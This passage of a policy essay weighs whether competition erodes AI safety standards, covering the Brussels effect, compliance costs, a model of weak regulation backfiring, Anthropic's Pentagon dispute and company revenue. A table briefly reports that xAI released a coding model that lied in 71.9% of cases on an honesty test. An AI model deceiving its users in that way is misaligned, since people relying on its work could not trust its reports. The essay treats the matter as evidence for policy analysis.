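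Regulatory capacity has little effect unless the regulator also prefers strict rules. A firm that meets the strictest standard usually also meets the laxer ones, so only the strictest can spread this way. Bradford attributes the EU's strictness to its aversion to risk and its habit of acting before a danger is certain. That preference has weakened somewhat on AI, since the EU has postponed part of the AI Act.

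The targets of the rule must also be unable to escape it by moving. European shoppers will not move abroad to get an agent with fewer prompts, and a vendor that moves its servers abroad must still meet the rules for selling to them. Business customers have more choice about where to operate. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of a hedge fund that moves its assets out of the EU when regulation makes a financial product more expensive, though they expect few firms to move existing operations because of the AI Act. A rule on how developers train their models would be easier to avoid, because a developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another.

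The last condition, which Bradford calls non-divisibility, is the hardest for an agent to meet. A firm applies a rule worldwide only if it cannot cheaply divide its business by market. Sometimes the law makes division impossible. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the two American companies could not merge in the United States alone. Sometimes division is possible but expensive. American farmers who grow genetically modified crops for some markets and unmodified ones for others need separate fields, equipment and storage, and some have chosen to grow only varieties that the EU approves. DVDs are easy to divide because region codes let distributors sell different versions in different places.

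An agent's permissions are more like DVDs than crops. A vendor can require approval for purchases in France and waive it in Texas by changing a setting on its own servers. It will keep the French rule everywhere only if

cost of running separate versions > profit lost abroad by keeping the strict version.

For a confirmation step, the cost of keeping separate settings for each market is close to zero. In the earlier example of two vendors, dropping the step raised a vendor's profit by 10 whatever its rival did. If that market were the vendor's foreign one, it would keep the step there only if separate settings cost more than 10.

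Properties that come from training are harder to vary by country because, as Siegmann and Anderljung point out, a developer may have to split its product at an early stage and then maintain two versions in parallel. If Europe required developers to train models to resist manipulation by hostile websites, few would train a second, weaker model for everyone else. Bradford's theory therefore gives more hope for safety standards that shape the model than for autonomy standards. But some safety measures are divisible. A filter that screens questions and answers runs alongside the model, so a vendor could turn it off in some countries. The main deterrent might be embarrassment, like that Nestlé faced when critics accused it of selling more hazardous products in some developing countries.

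### A forecast from 2022

While the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that parts of it would spread through both companies and foreign laws. The proposal's strictest duties applied to "high-risk" uses, which made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU market for AI. They thought companies were most likely to apply these duties worldwide for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and some legal software, and less likely to do so for credit scoring, where markets tend to be regional. They also expected some developers to delay launches in Europe, as OpenAI later did with Dots.

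The EU's proposal did not class general-purpose models as high-risk, but Siegmann and Anderljung noted that lawmakers might add duties for them. The EU has since added such duties and, like California and New York, now requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. The Brussels effect could explain the similarity, but Anthropic's explanation is that the companies' voluntary frameworks helped shape the laws in all three places.

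Siegmann and Anderljung thought China more likely than the United States to adopt rules like the EU's, and American federal politics has moved away from such rules. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote him as one of many politicians who cite a race with China as a reason for light rules. Siegmann and Anderljung did not foresee how far competition between countries would become an argument against copying Europe.

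### Copying a careful rival

Standards might also rise without government action if one company's safety measures put pressure on others to match them. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and says it was one aim of its 2023 safety policy. It hoped other developers would publish similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or the basis for laws.

According to Anthropic, much of this happened, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind following soon after and lawmakers later. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had found its own filters affordable.

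Winning customers is only one possible reason for the copying, and customers can reward only the safety they can see. A "credence good" is a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it, and Siegmann and Anderljung think some AI systems are credence goods. Sellers of such products tend to compete on price and other things buyers notice, unless buyers can identify safe products by a certificate or a trusted brand. Customers notice when an agent orders the wrong shoes, so vendors have a commercial reason to make agents reliable. But customers see no benefit from a filter that keeps a stranger from getting help with a pathogen, and the filter may also block a student's harmless question.

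Rivals therefore probably had other reasons to copy the biological filters. They may have feared for their reputations, expected regulation, or faced pressure from their own staff. Siegmann and Anderljung note that employees of large technology companies have campaigned against their employers' decisions. Anthropic's account does not separate these motives or show that its policy caused its rivals' decisions.

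Copying is also weak evidence about expensive measures. A framework is easy to publish, and a company can rewrite it later, as Anthropic did in 2026. The filters are better evidence, because companies had to develop them and keep them running. Copying can also make a safeguard cheaper, because once one company has found out whether it works, others can start from that result. But a company that delays a release loses sales no matter how many others have done so before, and Anthropic gives no example of a rival that accepted a long delay because Anthropic had.

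Anthropic had also hoped that its danger thresholds would persuade others to act, and says this mostly failed. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Rivals are unlikely to copy a burdensome precaution when the company proposing it cannot show that it is necessary.

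### How much a head start is worth

Developers have less reason to rush if releasing first brings only a small advantage. In the earlier example based on Choi and colleagues' model, where the two products were either both safe or both unsafe, the first firm to release kept 90% of the market. With the other figures unchanged, that share must exceed five sixths for each firm to release early regardless of what its rival does. If the share is below two thirds, both firms wait and test.

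Arbel and Tokson give reasons to expect a small advantage. AI products have few network effects. Unlike a social network, they do not become much more useful to each customer as more people join. Knowledge also spreads quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, and revealed little about its methods. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

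Some technologies give lasting leads, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson reply that those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skill, which are harder to copy than software. A more serious objection is that an AI able to improve itself could turn a small lead into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, but accept that a lead could last if self-improvement brought exponential gains. They also concede that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether AI companies can build lasting commercial advantages.

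Their argument is mainly about models and the rivalry between the United States and China, and it fits consumer agents less well. A customer can try another chatbot in a minute, but an agent that has learned its user's habits is harder to replace, as Choi and colleagues point out.

Easy switching would not protect every standard, either. It reduces the reward for releasing a product early, which helps a developer that wants to spend longer on testing. But it also makes it easier for customers to leave a vendor whose agent asks for approval when a rival's does not. Easy switching could therefore protect safety testing before release better than it protects requests for approval afterwards.

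## The case against imposing a common minimum

Even where competition weakens a safeguard, a law requiring it of every firm can do harm. The law may burden small firms more than large ones, make products less safe, shut out suppliers from poorer countries, or favor foreign rivals it does not bind. Some of these risks are reasons to write a minimum standard differently rather than to have none.

### The compute threshold in Anthropic's draft bill

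In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The draft treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would just exceed the threshold. Developers can calculate this total before training, when nobody can yet test the model, but it measures danger only indirectly.

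David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, objected to the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. On 17 October he wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

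Sacks also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulated firms shape the rules to benefit themselves. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use (reported in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

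Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small developers. Suppose that evaluators, security staff and lawyers cost any covered developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 25% for one earning $20 million. The large company gains from the difference whatever its motives. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process. An industry can thrive while its small firms disappear, so Fortune's (2026) reply to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation does not answer the objection about fixed costs.

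A fixed threshold also reaches more firms as computing gets cheaper. If a training run at the threshold costs $20 million today and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $2.5 million in six years. Congress could let a regulator raise the threshold as the largest models grow. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, so a frontier model that was dangerous in 2026 will be no safer in 2030 just because larger ones exist. Sacks is right that 10²⁵ no longer marks the frontier, but that does not mean only frontier models need rules.

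Another answer is to exempt small firms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A law can also spare businesses that customise somebody else's model. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Provisions like these would address much of Sacks's complaint about cost.

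They would also leave some dangerous products uncovered. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Adam Gleave, who runs the research company FAR.AI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market."

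An exemption can also bring back the competitive problem. In the earlier example of two shopping agents, suppose the law makes vendor A keep the confirmation step but exempts B. A then earns 35 and B earns 60, so A is worse off than with no law, when each would earn 45. Exempting only small companies limits this problem, because B loses its exemption once it has taken enough of A's customers. A size limit does less to prevent catastrophic harm, since a company with few customers could still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

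A common minimum can also disadvantage developers for reasons other than size. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can run and alter a copy. Such a developer cannot meet a duty to monitor users or recall a model, however rich it is. OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their leading models closed, have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios observed in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that closed developers stand to benefit from scrutiny of open models.

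Exemptions therefore work best when they depend on how much each duty costs. A start-up can add an approval screen for payments cheaply, so there is little reason to exempt it. Months of outside testing cost much more, so a government could require them only for models with dangerous capabilities and help small developers pay.

### Supervision designed by the companies

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a different objection. He wants more AI regulation and believes Amodei is sincere, but he opposes letting the industry design its own supervision because even well-meaning companies will propose what suits them. His main example is Amodei's September proposal to place outside evaluators inside each frontier developer. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

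Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator whose salary comes from the developer's own backers is hardly independent, and that one paid a fifth as much as the developer's staff will eventually apply for a job with the developer. He expects such evaluators to behave more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

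Amodei has since made embedded evaluators one of his five principles for a federal law, which would supply the legal force that Karpf found missing. Anthropic's October draft was less reassuring about the evaluators' independence. It let developers pay them as long as this did not affect their judgement, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could also certify themselves. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

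American companies still pay their own accountants, so payment alone need not ruin an audit. After Enron, Congress created a public board to register, inspect and discipline accounting firms. The FRONTIER Act, a rival AI bill introduced in July 2026, similarly includes standards for evaluators. Developers can share what officials need to learn about their models without choosing who checks them. Karpf's argument is strong against the self-certified evaluators in Anthropic's draft, but much weaker against a minimum that a public body writes and enforces.

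### How a low bar can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum set too low can make a product less safe when two firms build it in turn, even though firms that already exceed the minimum could carry on as before.

In the model, a developer trains a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it, as a start-up might turn a language model into a shopping agent. A regulator first sets a minimum safety level for each firm's version. The firms then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the developer decides how safe to make the AI model, and then the specialist decides how much safety to add. If either firm withdraws, neither earns anything.

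The simplest version measures safety as a single number and assumes that buyers pay more for a safer product. If the developer brings the model to level *g* and the specialist raises it to *s*, the product earns *s*. Each firm pays the square of the safety it added, so every further improvement costs more than the last. With the revenue split equally, the profits are

developer: *s*/2 − *g*²

specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)²

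With no rule, each firm adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49 but requires nothing of the developer, the developer can stop working on safety altogether, because the law will make the specialist do it. The specialist then pays 0.49², or about 0.240, out of revenue of 0.245, which leaves a small profit and makes complying better than walking away.

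| Rule | Safety of the developer's model | Safety of the final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but with the same equal split, a minimum of 0.4 lowers safety to 0.4. Below 0.375, the effect disappears because the developer earns more by ignoring the rule and investing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed split that gives both firms a share, some weak minimum on the specialist lowers safety.

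They also prove that a minimum for the specialist cannot backfire in this way if it is at least as high as the safety the firms would have reached without it. But a high minimum for the specialist alone can still be unfair. If it were 1, the developer would add only 0.29, just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing, and the specialist would earn nothing.

Strong minimums for both firms, as in the table's last row, double the product's safety and increase both firms' earnings. The firms could not reach this result by promising each other to do more, because once the developer had brought the model to 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.313 by adding 0.25 and only 0.25 by adding the 0.5 it had promised. The developer would foresee this and do less itself. The law makes the promise believable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms openly ask for regulation.

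Similar results appear when the firms choose performance as well as safety. In an example with three specialists, a minimum for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe than they were with no rule. Adding a minimum for the developer removed the effect.

This danger arises only where developers already do some voluntary safety work. Buyers will pay for an agent that orders the right shoes, so a low legal standard for reliability could give a developer an excuse to do less. Buyers pay little for protecting strangers, and where firms already do almost nothing for strangers, a weak rule has little voluntary work to displace. The model also assumes that a specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. A start-up can add an approval screen, but it may be unable to retrain an AI model that obeys instructions hidden on a website. A law on agents would therefore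 need to bind the company that trains the AI model as well as the one that sells the agent.

Weak rules can also do harm by preventing stronger ones. Hashim made this case against Anthropic's draft, which would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Commerce Department would have had no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so only Congress could have made the rules stricter later. To block a model, the department would have had to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim added that the draft would have required the court to consider the harm that blocking the model might do, but not the harm of allowing it.

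Sacks thought the bill covered too many companies, while safety advocates thought it required too little of them. Both criticisms can be correct. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the backlash. In a passage from his November essay quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. Such a law could still be too weak, but states and courts would be able to do more.

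### Labour standards and disguised protection

Governments in poorer countries have a different reason to distrust common minimums. A rich country can use one to keep out their exports. In the 1990s the United States, France and several other countries wanted the World Trade Organization to take up labour standards, which might eventually have let members restrict imports from countries that violated workers' rights. India, Malaysia, Egypt and many other developing countries opposed the proposal.

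Their main export advantage was cheap labour, and the people asking for the link included unions and manufacturers who competed with their goods. A government under pressure from its own textile industry would have decided whether a foreign one deserved access to its market. There was also recent evidence that trade threats could hurt the people they were supposed to help. In 1993, after an American senator proposed banning imports made by children, garment factories in Bangladesh dismissed tens of thousands of child workers. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, later reported that some had moved to worse work, including stone-crushing and prostitution.

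Trade ministers reached a compromise in Singapore in December 1996. Their declaration renewed their commitment to core labour standards and named the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that adopts labour conventions, as the body to deal with them. It also rejected the use of labour standards for protectionist purposes and said that the comparative advantage of low-wage countries "must in no way be put into question". The ILO cannot itself impose trade penalties. Governments that still wanted to link the standards to trade wrote labour clauses into their own agreements.

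Supporters of labour clauses reply that core rights are different from equal wages. In 1998 the ILO listed four groups of fundamental rights: freedom to organise and bargain collectively, and freedom from forced labour, child labour and discrimination. It added a safe and healthy workplace in 2022. None of these sets a wage. If a garment worker earns $1 an hour in one country and $15 in another, a rule requiring equal pay would destroy the poorer country's advantage, while a ban on forced labour would leave nearly all of it. Core rights can still raise costs, because workers who can bargain may win higher pay and safer factories cost money, but a poor country can meet them and remain competitive.

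An AI agent vendor in Nairobi can add an approval step for payments and still charge less than one in San Francisco. A rule that every vendor must hire an evaluator from a short list of American firms would take away much of that advantage, and might protect users no better than a rule that also accepted competent Kenyan evaluators. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base product rules on performance rather than design where appropriate, but it covers goods, and an agent running on a distant server looks more like a service.

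### Rivals that the rule does not bind

A minimum that covers only some countries may move business or technical leadership to the rest. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American developers and policymakers worry most about China, where open-weight models are closing the gap. In June 2026, Sacks warned that restricting access to the most advanced American models could undercut Trump's strategy for the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

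This worry applies much more to some rules than to others. If the United States required approval before an agent makes a payment, the rule could bind Chinese and American vendors equally when they sold to Americans, and American vendors could still turn off the approval step in other countries. But a U.S. limit on how fast companies may develop new models would hold back American developers in every market and would not affect a developer in Beijing.

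How much such a limit costs depends on the size of the lead and on whether the rival slows down too. If a country leads by *L* months, its rule delays its own developers by *D* months, and the rival loses a fraction *f* of that delay, the remaining lead is

*L* − *D*(1 − *f*).

If a developer has a hypothetical lead of eight months, a two-month delay leaves it at least six months ahead. A one-year delay puts its rival four months ahead if the rival continues at full speed. But a rival that copies the leader's methods, or trains on the answers of the leader's models, has less to copy when the leader slows down. If the rival loses half as much time as the leader, the leader is still two months ahead after a one-year delay. Nobody knows what this fraction, *f*, is, and it would probably shrink as the rival caught up and had less to learn.

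According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers the objection by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can hold China back in other ways, including chip export controls. That is plausible for a delay of a few months. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

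A rival outside the agreement may still have to follow the rule if it needs customers inside, as a Chinese company selling shopping agents in Europe would. Open-weight models complicate this because people can download them without buying anything from the developer, but a government can still regulate local businesses that build agents on them. Losing access to foreign customers is a much weaker threat to a developer that can earn enough from China's domestic market, and no threat to a military laboratory.

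## Does restraint cost AI developers business?

Most of the arguments so far depend on the assumption that a careful developer loses business. A customer may take a contract elsewhere, a rival may gain months of sales while a release is delayed, users may tire of an agent that keeps asking or refusing, and compliance takes staff, tests and lawyers. The best documented loss is a contract with the US military.

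### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, but barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion.

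Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. By his account, officials had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. He called the threats contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Common Dreams reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the demand "simple, common-sense" and said no company would dictate how the military made operational decisions.

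The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). Within hours OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the military's classified systems. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's worries, but that critics think the agreement still allows a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's refusal changed the military's supplier but may have had much less effect on what the military could do.

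Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, by the technology trade association CCIA, 2026). On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on the narrower statute. She found that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, and permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures before her (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*).

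On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under the other statute, a 2018 law on government purchasing. That law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. The majority replied that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

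The rulings can stand together because the appeals court said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse judged that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

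In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label. If so, a supplier that limits how the military may use its product could lose far more than one sale. A minimum standard binding every AI company might not help unless the law also bound the government, because here the government was the customer and wanted the limits removed.

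### What Anthropic lost and gained

The dispute put a $200 million Pentagon contract at risk, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales* summarises court filings in which the executives predicted an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual revenue tied to existing and expected defence contracts. They thought the government's actions could cut the company's total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

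Anthropic had already lost some business. One partner switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, which ended Anthropic's hopes of more than $100 million in revenue. A financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract, citing the dispute. Talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million had run into trouble.

The larger figures are forecasts by a company that had a reason to estimate high, because it was asking a court to block the designation. Days earlier, Amodei had assured customers in *A statement from Dario Amodei* that the vast majority of them were unaffected, because the designation covered only work done directly under the department's contracts. Both the forecasts and the assurance could be true, since nervous customers may leave without any legal need to.

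Consumers, by contrast, turned to Claude. It rose from 131st among free iPhone apps in the United States on 30 January to first on the weekend after Amodei's refusal, the trade publication Digiday reported. On 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the day before, according to the market research company Sensor Tower. That figure reflects a burst of anger but doesn't measure how many people left for good. Anthropic said its paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year (Market Realist). But Claude had already spent most of February in the top 20 and reached sixth place the day before Amodei published his refusal, so the dispute explains only part of the rise.

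Business revenue matters more to Anthropic, and it kept growing. The table shows its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) gives the figures up to March, and the later figures are estimates from the research firm Sacra's *Anthropic*.

| Date | Annual run rate |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
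| February 2026 | about $14 billion |
| Start of March 2026, days after the refusal | more than $19 billion |
| July 2026 | $65 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $80 billion |

The $150 million that executives expected to lose immediately was less than 1% of the run rate in early March. Most of the rise from $9 billion to $19 billion came before the refusal, so the refusal cannot have caused that growth. The later figures rule out a collapse, but they don't count the contracts that cautious customers never signed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic still listed the dispute among the risks to investors in October.

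### A cautious firm that prospered

Investors were willing to back Anthropic, a company known for caution. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The first day's closing price valued it at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*).

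In April of that year Anthropic had also held back its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

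The restriction fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. In the third quarter, with Fable 5 on sale throughout, revenue rose to $17.0 billion. The delay of about two months did not visibly hurt sales, but nobody knows what an unrestricted release in April would have earned. Such a delay also loses a developer little business if no rival has a comparable model to sell in the meantime.

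One firm's success does not show that restraint cost it little business, because the success may have had other causes. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Suppose restraint had reduced the company's sales by a tenth. Without restraint, its October run rate would then have been about $89 billion instead of $80 billion. Even $80 billion is almost nine times the previous December's figure, so the company would look successful either way.

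Commercial success may also lead to restraint. A company with more demand than it can serve can turn a customer away without losing sales, while a struggling one may not be able to. Comparing Anthropic with less careful rivals would not solve this problem, because the companies also differ in their models, customers and prices. A better test would follow several similar firms before and after only some of them adopted the same precaution. Such a test is hard to find because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they all change their products every few months.

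Anthropic's record refutes the strongest version of the premise, that any costly precaution will ruin the firm that takes it. Amodei wrote in February that the company had also given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The company survived that loss too, though the decision was partly self-interested, since Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's answers.

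A longer delay could be much harder to afford. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than three years of revenue at October's run rate. Anthropic's structure protects it from some shareholder pressure. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of directors, and a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But Anthropic still has to pay its suppliers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models.

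### Commitments that gave way at release

Developers know their own sales forecasts, so their behaviour is indirect evidence of what they think a delay would cost. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and possible violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three releases that the group believes broke a company's own rules.

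| Company | What it had committed to | What it released | Its reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To add safeguards against misaligned behaviour when a model reaches "High" capability in cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at that level, with measures that it said might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were meant only for models that can also work alone over long periods |
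| Google | To run new evaluations after a material increase in performance | An updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro | The mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so earlier evaluations applied, and additional ones had confirmed it was safe |
| xAI | Not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, a week after publishing the limit | The limit did not apply to a model designed for coding |

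The replies vary in strength. OpenAI's depends on an ability that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure, and two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. Google may have done the necessary tests in private. But a week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model before it was announced. xAI's reply is the weakest, because a coding agent that acts on its own has more opportunity than a chatbot to do harm by deceiving its user.

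Gallagher lists commitments that seem to have failed but does not list releases that companies held back to honour one, so her cases cannot show how often commitments fail. They also leave unclear how much work compliance would have taken. xAI would have had to retrain its model or abandon the release, while Google might only have had to publish results it already had. Both went ahead with their releases, which suggests that fear of losing time can outweigh a promise even when keeping it might take little work. Haste and poor internal procedures could also explain some of this behaviour.

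Commercial pressure can also affect safety tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said that its promise to pause had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a developer that tests the product it sells has a reason to find it safe, especially when a delay would be costly.

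Anthropic replaced that promise in the same month that it refused the Pentagon. Refusing the Pentagon risked one large customer, while keeping the promise could have caused Anthropic to fall behind other leading developers. This fits the idea that developers keep restraints when they can bear the commercial consequences, though Anthropic also gave reasons for replacing the promise that were unrelated to sales.

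### Prompts, refusals and late launches

The 15-unit shift in profit between the two hypothetical vendors is still an assumption. Complaints about Operator's interruptions show that some people disliked them, but not how many stopped using it. The surge in Claude installs in February doesn't measure this effect either, because those customers were responding to a stand on weapons and surveillance rather than comparing two shopping agents and choosing the one with more prompts.

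A vendor could test whether restraint drives customers away. It could give half its new users an agent that asks before every purchase and the other half one that asks only above $50, then compare how many in each group still use the agent after three months. It would also need to count mistaken orders and refunds, since a group that buys more may also return more. A large difference in use would support the argument that competition makes a law necessary, while a small one would weaken it. Vendors have little reason to publish such results, especially if they show that a safeguard loses customers.

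Refusing harmless requests can lose a developer business, because users may turn to a rival's model. Fable 5's safeguards reduce this loss by giving some users a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. The remaining loss depends on how often the safeguards catch ordinary requests and how much worse the weaker model's answers are.

The business lost to a late launch in Europe is also hard to estimate from the length of the delay alone, because some customers who could not get Dots at first will have signed up later. One could compare user numbers in Europe and the United States the same number of weeks after each launch, though differences in income and habits would make the comparison less reliable. The effect on competition depends on whether rivals have to wait too. If every vendor needs the same approval, all of them lose some early sales, but none gains a head start from the rule.

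### The expense of compliance

Anthropic has said the cost of its safeguards has been reasonable so far, but a demanding standard could cost much more. That cost is hard to estimate from current laws, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act largely let each developer decide what its required safety framework contains.

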